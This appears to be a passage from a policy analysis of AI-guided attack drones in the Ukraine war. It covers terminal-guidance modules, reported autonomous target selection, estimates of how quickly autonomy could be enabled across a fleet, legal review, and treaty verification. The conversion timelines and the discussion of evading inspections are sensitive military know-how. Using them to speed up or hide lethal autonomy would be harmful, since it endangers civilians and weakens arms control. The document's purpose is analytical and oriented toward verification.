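Several of The Fourth Law's later products needed hardware as well as software. Its second module, TFL-2, which calculates when a drone should drop a bomb, includes a laser rangefinder. Its module for spotting Shahed drones works with a thermal camera. The Kolibri's claimed range of 40 km comes from a larger battery and a radio that uses two frequency bands. TFL-1 could not be fitted to fixed-wing drones when Ukraine's Arms Monitor described it, but the company planned to adapt it for them once it had enough money.

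The distance at which the software can take over also seems to have grown, but the reason is unclear. The company gave it as 500 metres in July 2025, and soldiers told Le Monde 400 to 500 metres that autumn. In July 2026, DroneXL reported up to 1,000 metres for the Kolibri. Either better software or a better camera could explain the increase, and neither DroneXL nor the company attributes it to an update. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives both 500 metres and 500 to 1,000 metres in the same article, so part of the apparent increase may come from different ways of describing the same module.

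The extra distance is hard to gain because a target twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. If a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and spans 400 metres at a distance of 500 metres, a 6-metre vehicle is about 10 pixels wide at that distance and only about 5 at 1,000 metres. New code can make better use of those pixels but cannot add detail that the camera did not record.

Modules already in the field can get new software. Litnarovych reports that crews can install an update in minutes, and the company's funding announcement, in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, mentions over-the-air updates. With either method, someone has to unbox a stored drone and switch it on. The company sells its own drones in sets of 100. If each drone took five minutes, one technician would need more than eight hours to update a set.

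These claims describe what the system allows. The company has not published release dates or how many fielded modules received each version, so the release interval and fleet time of TFL-1's software are unknown. As with Russia's Mavics, a new version might reach most of a brigade's drones as lost ones are replaced, even if technicians never update the old ones.

According to Velhan, the TFL-1 module works only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian troops cannot put a captured one on their own drones. If software enforces this restriction, Russian programmers may eventually find a way around it, as Russian volunteers did with the limits on DJI's drones.

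### How often guided drones hit

The Fourth Law said in June 2025 that its module improved strike success two to three times, then said two to five times in July and two to four in September. In September, Azhnyuk put the extra cost at about 10%. DroneXL calculated that each successful strike would cost roughly 40 to 70% less if the module raised the price of a drone by 10 to 20% and produced two to four times as many hits. That calculation relies on The Fourth Law's own success figures, and nobody has published a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the module.

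Results from users are mixed. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a combat hit rate of about 80% for the company's own drone, but a Nemesis pilot told Le Monde that roughly half of his brigade's first 20 strikes with the module succeeded. If each strike had an 80% chance of success, 11 or fewer successes in 20 would happen only about 1% of the time. Nemesis may have been using the module on harder targets, or its pilots may still have been learning. The two sources may also define success differently, since a drone can hit a vehicle without destroying it.

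Succeeding in half of strikes could still be a large improvement. If the module doubled or quadrupled Nemesis's success rate to reach that level, 13 to 25% of the brigade's strikes had succeeded before.

The software is particularly weak at recognising soldiers on foot. An engineer quoted in the same reporting said many developers were working on AI guidance, but reliable performance was "extremely difficult", especially against infantry when the drone lacks advanced optics. In the camera example above, a soldier half a metre across would be less than one pixel wide at 500 metres. A pilot can often guess from movement or a path through the snow that somebody is there, but an image that small gives almost no information to a model looking for the shape of a person.

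Moving vehicles seem to be less of a problem than they were. A soldier in the early trial said the module could follow a moving target from 400 metres, and DroneXL reports that the Kolibri can lock on to a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h. However, a drone with a top speed of 80 km/h, such as The Fourth Law's own, could hit that vehicle head-on or from the side but could not catch it from behind.

Russia's Lancet-3, a fixed-wing attack drone, got machine vision in 2023. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reported that the Lancet's lock-on mode had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A tracker would fail this way if background had got into its stored patch, though the video alone cannot confirm the cause. Other footage showed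 Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but not pursuing camouflaged targets.

### How many drones have it

Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most drones at the front would have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by mid-June 2026 at the latest. No published count shows whether he was right. The best dated figure is from July 2026, when DroneXL, citing the Ukrainian site The Defender, reported "tens of thousands" of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules.

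The share of Ukraine's FPV drones that have the modules depends on how many FPV drones it makes. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, puts production at "millions" a year. If that means 4 million, or about 333,000 a month, 20,000 to 90,000 drones with the modules would be 6 to 27% of the monthly total. If it means only 2 million, the share would be 12 to 54%.

Other companies make guidance modules too, so the total share must be higher than The Fourth Law's. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a third of new Ukrainian FPV drones had terminal guidance in mid-2026. This is a share of production, but most FPV drones fly within months of leaving the factory, so the share at the front should be similar.

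Fibre-optic drones had risen to 70% of the National Guard's total by September 2026. They have little need for terminal guidance, and if few of them carried a guidance module, no more than about 30% of the Guard's drones could have had one. This supports an estimate that well under half of drones had a module, at least in part of the force.

DroneXL, however, says it reported in October 2025 that last-mile targeting, another name for terminal guidance, was already "standard practice" across Ukraine's FPV fleet. This is hard to reconcile with about 20 brigades using TFL-1 a month later, unless other companies' modules were far more common. DroneXL may have meant that crews routinely used such guidance wherever they had it.

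Opinions also differ on whether the guidance has solved the jamming problem. Axe thinks it largely has. Azhnyuk said in April 2026 that manufacturers and units were moving from fibre-optic drones to autonomous ones during a shortage of cable. But he sells the autonomous technology, and the National Guard moved towards fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Some units may have preferred these because the cable lets the pilot watch and steer until impact, which a tracker working alone does not.

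### Interceptors and longer-range drones

An interceptor drone has to hit a fast-moving target. If it flies at 250 km/h and a Shahed at 180 km/h, it closes a 1,000-metre gap in about 51 seconds from behind, or about 8 seconds head-on. Azhnyuk told the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that controlling the interceptor at such speeds is harder than detecting and tracking a drone, particularly in thin air, strong wind and the turbulence behind a Shahed.

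The company's first product for this job, a module launched in 2025, therefore left the flying to the pilot. It finds a Shahed in the thermal image and outlines it in green, while the pilot decides when and from where to attack. The company claims a detection range of 50 to 1,000 metres, depending on the weather, and a recognition accuracy of about 80%. It does not say how many of the errors were missed Shaheds and how many were other objects wrongly outlined. The developers were working on automatic guidance and automated attack decisions, so later software may do more of the pilot's job.

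Axe dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. From spring 2026, Ukraine used these middle-strike drones against Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year, far fewer than its FPVs, so manufacturers could equip them all with far fewer guidance modules.

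DroneXL reported in October 2025 that Ukraine had people choose the targets for deep strikes because those drones spend hours flying over civilian areas. An FPV drone that picks the wrong target near the front is more likely to hit an empty field or a military vehicle. Range therefore affects which decisions an army will leave to recognition software, even if the software is the same.

### Russian guidance and the V2U

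Russia fielded a drone with machine vision before Ukraine did. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers mentioned the technology when they introduced the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision a month later. Large-scale use on FPV drones took roughly another year.

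The Tyuvik, a Russian light attack drone that homes in on its target, is a later example with a similar interval. Its developers first presented and tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production eleven months later, in mid-May 2025. The announcement does not show when soldiers received the drones or how many they received.

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a reported range of 100 km. In November 2025 Ukrainian experts described its navigation as partly autonomous. They believed the drone was entering mass production, but their account includes no production figures. Autonomous navigation lets a drone find its way to an area without satellites or a pilot, but does not necessarily mean that the drone chooses what to attack there.

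### Attacks in which no person may have chosen the target

With all the guidance described so far, a person first chooses the target. Drones have also reportedly chosen targets themselves, and the earliest report concerns Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones entered a "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input.

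Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and the account depends on one man in the industry. It became public on 10 June 2026, about two years after the reported event. If it is true, an army can use autonomous engagement in combat long before outsiders learn of it, so the lack of earlier reports is weak evidence that nobody did. According to the account, someone switched on a mode, so the drones must already have had the necessary software.

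In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported that Ukrainian drones had coordinated with each other and chosen when and how to attack Russian forces. Choosing when and how to attack is a narrower decision than choosing the target. If a person picks a trench and three drones work out which of them strikes first, the person has still chosen what to attack. The Fourth Law warned that people often overuse the word "swarm" for basic coordination.

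The most detailed evidence concerns a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to the station, where its software was to pick the final target, such as a propane tank, from the types it had been trained to recognise.

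The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wrecks, with unencrypted data that included terrain images for navigation. They also said the code showed which kinds of target the drones were trained to recognise and attack.

The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but not that the drone chose its own target. A drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images would also need a camera and a computer, and would transmit nothing. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and only Ukrainian officials and experts are known to have examined it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three people. According to Tu.no's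 *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, which is a more cautious conclusion than saying that the drone chose whom to kill.

*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also rely on The New York Times, so they add no independent confirmation.

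A person chose the petrol station and the software chose the propane tank to strike there, so whether this was autonomous engagement depends on which of the two counts as the target. The American directive would leave the same doubt, because the tanks at one station might count as a specific target group. A drone sent to look for propane tanks anywhere in a district would be a clearer case of autonomous engagement.

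Tu.no reports that the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station and that the debris killed the three people. The drone may have crashed before using its recognition software, so the deaths do not show that the software worked.

Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, two months before the deadly July attack. They had found similar wrecks before that attack, and some drones had failed to explode. These dates show only when the drones appeared over one city. Russian engineers must have started work earlier, but it is unknown how much earlier.

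Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were carrying out their own test attacks in Russian-occupied Crimea, using AI systems that select targets independently. As of August 2026, there were no reports of deaths from those attacks.

### What Ukrainian soldiers and officials say about who decides

In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, published a report headlined "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". One person it quoted was delighted that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and draw a square around it when the pilot may not see it. The quotation describes recognition software helping a pilot, although the headline suggests autonomous engagement.

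Related video reports from the same broadcaster also give mixed accounts of how autonomous the drones are. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* describes drones that find, follow and destroy a target by themselves, but also reports Ukrainian soldiers saying that people still decide whether to attack. In Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, military officials say that people decide on lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer. The claims of autonomy and human control could both be true if a person approves the attack before the drone starts searching, or approves a target the software has found.

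Official policy favours keeping a person involved. The AI centre that Ukraine's defence ministry opened in March 2026 describes its approach as "human in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that ban would rule out TFL-1, which the defence ministry has certified, so it presumably covers the decision to attack, not the steering.

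Militaries also have technical reasons to keep a person involved. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. The Fourth Law expected operators to remain necessary for the next two or three years, and thought drones might carry out some standard missions alone in five to ten years. President Zelensky has warned that change could come sooner, with AI leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

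## How quickly autonomy could be switched on across a force

Ukrainian developers expect drones to need operators for some years yet. In arms control, however, Altmann argues that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously, because its software can be changed quickly. Even if inspectors read an armed drone's control program and found that it attacked only on a person's command, the state could upload a modified version afterwards.

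He had already made a more qualified version of this claim in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). If a weapon already finds, identifies and ranks targets and waits only for a "go" signal, they wrote, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. A remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might also need new software. But they expected militarily potent autonomous weapons to require extensive development and testing, which a state would find hard to hide.

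Both works describe the change to a single weapon, which may take minutes. For a force, the relevant measure is fleet time, and whether that counts as quick depends on the situation. A three-month conversion could escape inspectors who visit once a year but would come too late for a six-week war. A state might also get what it wants after converting a few thousand drones, long before it has converted most of its fleet.

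### When the function is already there

Autonomy can be switched on fastest when it is already built into the weapon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that lethal autonomy may sometimes be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. Air defence systems have had such settings for decades. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot and Aegis often have a fully automated mode for large missile attacks, in which the computer picks the targets and fires faster than a person could.

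To switch on a latent function across a force, someone has to decide to do it, an order has to reach the crews, and the crews have to change the setting. Assuming the order takes a day to reach every unit and crews act on it before their next flight, most weapons in use would have the function within one to three days. Weapons in storage need not add delay, because crews can change the setting when they unpack them.

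Instructions to crews are the most likely cause of delay. In 1991 the Army's warning to Patriot crews was too vague to act on, and the fighter unit at Red Flag flew for a day with an old file because it did not know a new one existed. Instructions for an autonomous mode would also have to cover more. If a drone will attack any armoured vehicle in an area, friendly crews need to know when to stay out.

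A weapon may also carry several programs and switch between them. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between autonomy software from three companies during a three-hour flight and kept manoeuvring throughout, according to Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), an article from a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. However, the programs were already on board, and engineers had made them compatible beforehand. The demonstration involved flying the aircraft, not choosing targets.

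How quickly a force could switch on autonomy depends most on how many of its weapons already have it installed. This is also the hardest factor to determine, because a drone with a disabled autonomous mode looks exactly like one that has no such mode.

### Suitable hardware without the software

Now suppose that a force has 100,000 drones whose cameras and computers are good enough, but which have no software for choosing targets. The time to convert all of them is

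total time = time to build and test the software + number of drones ÷ installations per day.

The best public figure for the installation rate is 560 drones a day, which Russian service centres claimed in spring 2025. The table shows how long it would take to switch on autonomy across 100,000 drones at that rate and at ten times that rate, both with finished software and with software that needs another 12 months of work. The number of drones, the 12 months and the faster rate are assumptions.

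| State of the software at the start | 560 drones a day | 5,600 drones a day |
|---|---|---|
| Built and tested | 179 days | 18 days |
| Needs 12 months of work | 544 days | 383 days |

These times are for the whole stock. Installers would have the software on half the drones after 90 days at the lower rate, or 9 days at the higher one.

The higher rate is plausible, since it comes to 14 drones a day at each of the 400 centres that the Russian group claimed to have. If one installation takes five minutes, 100,000 take about 8,300 hours, which 400 technicians could finish in less than three eight-hour days. Bringing the drones and the technicians together would probably take longer than the installations.

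Installing the software ten times as fast saves 161 days in both rows. That cuts the total by 90% if the software is already finished, but by only 30% if it isn't. The most important input is therefore whether the software is ready when the inspectors leave. Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

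The calculation also assumes that all the drones are alike. Ukraine fields around 400 types, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. If one team of engineers needed two weeks to adapt and check the software for each type, ten teams would need 80 weeks to cover them all. They could cover the ten most common types in two weeks, and a force in a hurry would presumably start with those. A standard guidance module would reduce this work, because much of the software would run on the same small computer in every drone.

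### When the drones need new parts

Drones without a suitable computer need new hardware, but a force that uses up its drones quickly can replace them instead of modifying them. Ukraine's monthly use rose from about 10,000 drones in 2024 to an average of more than 200,000 in 2025, according to Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre. If Ukraine held a stock of 400,000 (an assumption) and used the oldest first, it would use up the last of the old drones in two months:

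400,000 drones ÷ 200,000 a month = 2 months.

That would require every drone to leave the factory with the new hardware from the first day, which is unrealistic. If the share of new drones with the hardware instead rose steadily from zero to 100% over a year, most of the stock would have it after seven months and all of it after fourteen. These times depend most on how fast factories can add the part. Even a year may be optimistic, since well under half of new Ukrainian drones probably had the TFL-1 module ten months after its mass production began.

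Replacement also matters for drones that need only new software. An army at war that uses 200,000 drones a month would go through a stock of 100,000 in about 15 days. It would do better to have factories load the new program than to recall drones from the front at 560 a day.

This route would barely work in peacetime. If the same force used 5,000 drones a month in training, it would take 80 months to use up 400,000. A state that wanted to convert its stock between two peacetime inspections would have to fit the parts by hand, unless it had already bought drones with spare computing power. Buying such drones would be legal under a ban like the one Altmann proposes, which allows remotely controlled weapons, and would make this one of the faster cases instead of the slowest.

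### What a target-choosing program has to get right

The estimates so far assume that a force can choose how long to test. The main reason to doubt that fixes for jamming are a good guide to autonomy is that autonomy may need much longer testing. A few dozen flights may show whether a new frequency gets past a jammer, and a failure usually means losing one drone. Terminal guidance software only has to track a target that a person has already picked, while software that chooses targets has to reject everything else it sees.

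Even software that rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones can select many civilian targets when most vehicles in an area are civilian. Suppose an area contains 100 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, and the software recognises 95% of the military vehicles but mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. It would select 95 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones, so about 30% of its targets would be civilian. A pilot who looked at each target before attacking might catch most of those mistakes.

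Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials in a row without an error. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. At 20 realistic trials a day, the tests would take 15 or 150 days, respectively. If engineers change the model after a failure, they may have to repeat most of the trials.

The result may also not hold elsewhere. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, warns that models can become much less accurate, with no outward sign, on images unlike those they were trained on. It gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not work well in Russia or Germany. A state that wants to convert a force quickly therefore needs data from the area where it expects to fight.

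Ukraine and Russia already have a lot of such data. CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. Each time a pilot accepts or rejects a target suggested by the software, the army gets another comparison between the software's judgment and the pilot's. Engineers could use those records to estimate how the software would have performed alone, much as the US Navy runs new Aegis code on a virtual twin while the old code controls the weapons.

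This weakens Gubrud and Altmann's argument that a state could not hide the testing. Much of the testing could take place during attacks in which a person makes every decision, so neither inspectors nor the enemy would see anything forbidden. But records from those attacks do not show how the software would search without a pilot choosing where the camera points. Some trials under full autonomy would still be necessary, though perhaps far fewer than Gubrud and Altmann expected in 2013.

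### Legal review

Testing and legal review add time once for each version of the software, no matter how many drones receive it. They belong with build and test time in the formula, so hiring more installers doesn't shorten them.

US policy requires an authorised lawyer to review every new or modified weapon. The lawyer asks whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. In the US Army, a central office, the National Security Law Division, conducts the reviews. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the office has to write a new legal opinion.

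Two Army lawyers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that this office "cannot possibly keep pace" with changes at the front. In their scenario, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks, and soldiers might need an updated model within hours.

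They give no figures for how long reviews take, but a central office becomes very slow if demand stays even a little above what it can handle. As an invented example, if the office finishes five reviews a week and units send it eight requests, 60 requests will be waiting after 20 weeks, and a new one will take 12 weeks to reach the front of the queue.

The two lawyers propose letting legal advisers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval at a higher level. The Army could also approve a basic system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre approve later modifications. A faster review board at the central office could handle the most urgent cases, using AI tools to sort the requests. They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly, including when retraining a model on new enemy tactics requires another review.

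Their argument is strongest for weapons that the Army has already approved as autonomous. Training such a weapon to recognize disguised targets leaves its purpose unchanged, and a local lawyer could reasonably make that judgment. Letting a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets is a much larger change, and it is hard to see it as anything but substantial. Delegating the decision about that change would also leave it to a lawyer who works beside the commander requesting the weapon.

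Over-the-air updates also make legal review harder. Lawyers used to examine weapons whose software changed little after fielding. According to the Lieber Institute article on autonomy software, rapid updates make it difficult to keep auditable records current. A lawyer may approve version 4 when most units are flying version 6.

### Senior approval and the waiver

American autonomous weapons generally also need the two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, one before formal development and one before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

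These are the rules in the 2023 text, which the Pentagon was due to update by early September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ordered annual reviews after that update, so the details may change often. The memorandum calls for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test AI systems rigorously.

The 2023 directive requires senior approval for a weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode, even if crews use only the semi-autonomous one. Once the weapon is approved, switching to the autonomous mode within the approved uses needs no further senior review, so the change could be very quick. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether a mode is "intended" to function autonomously, so the directive is less clear about a capability that a manufacturer builds in but the military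 says it does not intend to use.

As written, Department of Defense policy lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the approvals and the guidelines for reviewing weapons when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate sections on testing and on legal review by the services. The department also requires extra testing of each new operating state when engineers change a fielded system. Even with a waiver, then, an American force that followed its own rules would have to test the autonomous version and have a lawyer review it.

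The Pentagon has said little that would help outsiders estimate how long the senior review takes. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons.

A legislative provision listed by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. Because the notice would come after the decision, it would not slow it. Installers converting 5,600 drones a day could finish the whole stock of 100,000 in about 18 days, 12 days before the notice was due.

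The 2023 text exempts some uses from the senior review without a waiver, including supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment rather than people. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could count as "defending" a drone in enemy territory. Breaking Defense added that enemy tanks, though equipment, usually have people inside.

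### What a state under pressure might accept

These stages matter only if a state is willing to wait for them. A government that expects to lose a war may accept weapons that choose the wrong target 30% of the time in an area its own troops and most civilians have left. It may also skip trials and use the first thousand attacks as the test. Russian volunteers released firmware that stopped crews from turning off their motors, even though they were under less pressure than a general whose front is collapsing.

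States can also choose easier targets. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A working radar emits a distinctive signal, so the drone does not need a model trained on thousands of pictures. A force could give its drones a narrow task like this much sooner than it could trust them to tell soldiers from farmers.

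Militaries have a strong incentive to adopt autonomy. According to CSIS, a typical attack with a single FPV drone involves three to six people, and only software can relieve that burden. CSIS wants the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises now, because delay has drawbacks too. ARI argues that the heavy jamming and need for fast decisions that make autonomy attractive also leave nobody able to stop a mistaken attack.

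After almost five years of full-scale war, neither Ukraine nor Russia is known to have made a large part of its force autonomous. CSIS judged in 2026 that no one had fielded complete autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U came closest, although the same report elsewhere calls Russia's fielded systems fully autonomous. Both countries have had millions of drones, a great deal of combat video and strong reasons to adopt autonomy. If software that chooses targets were as easy to add as a new radio frequency, one of them would probably have added it on a large scale by now. Policy may be part of the main obstacle in Ukraine, but Russia has fewer policy restraints, so poor reliability is a more likely explanation there.

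Law could add a barrier where a government is inclined to rush. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The delay would presumably be a setting in the weapon's software, so a crew or engineer could change it as fast as any other setting, although doing so would be illegal. A US Senate panel approved other rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

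### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Since a state can change a drone's software after an inspection, Altmann and Kallenborn both propose checking how states have used their weapons. Altmann's method depends on records the state itself keeps. For each attack, the control station would store the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. The weapon would separately record when it fired.

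A computer would then calculate a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the original. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. Months later they could ask for some of the full records and check that they still produced the same hashes. This would let the state keep its operations secret during the fighting while preventing it from rewriting the records afterwards.

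Inspectors could examine a random sample of attacks instead of all of them. If 1% of recorded attacks had no human control, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would miss attacks by autonomous drones that a state had not registered. Inspectors also could not retrieve records from drones that destroy themselves, so Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station before the attack. For a drone with terminal guidance, the data should include the moment when the pilot marked the target, even if a jammer cut the link soon afterwards.

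Kallenborn's approach needs less cooperation. He argues that traditional arms control monitors production because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and equipment, whereas making a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. He would look for signs of autonomy in combat and in the wreckage. Drones that react much faster than people can are suspicious, as are hundreds of drones that respond together to unexpected events. An FPV drone usually has a crew of three to six people, so an attack by 300 at once would normally take 900 to 1,800 people. But large numbers alone are weak evidence of autonomy, because an army can program many drones to follow fixed routes.

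Drone wrecks may contain flight logs, images and code. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy; if it has no chip suited to AI, he considers that strong evidence against autonomy. The first test helped investigators in Zaporizhzhia, although they could not tell from a missing antenna who had chosen the target. Neither test helps with drones that have terminal guidance, because they carry both a radio and a capable computer whether or not a person picks their targets. As these drones become common, investigators will depend more on logs and code, which a military can encrypt or destroy.

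Checking how weapons were used avoids the problem of quick uploads, because it doesn't matter whether the software changed a year or an hour before the attack. But Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, though probably not much more than a year, to see the full records. A state with finished software could convert most of 100,000 drones in 9 days at the higher installation rate, and might end a short war before anyone established a violation. Kallenborn accepts that his approach would not deter every use, and relies on the prospect of later sanctions to discourage the worst ones.
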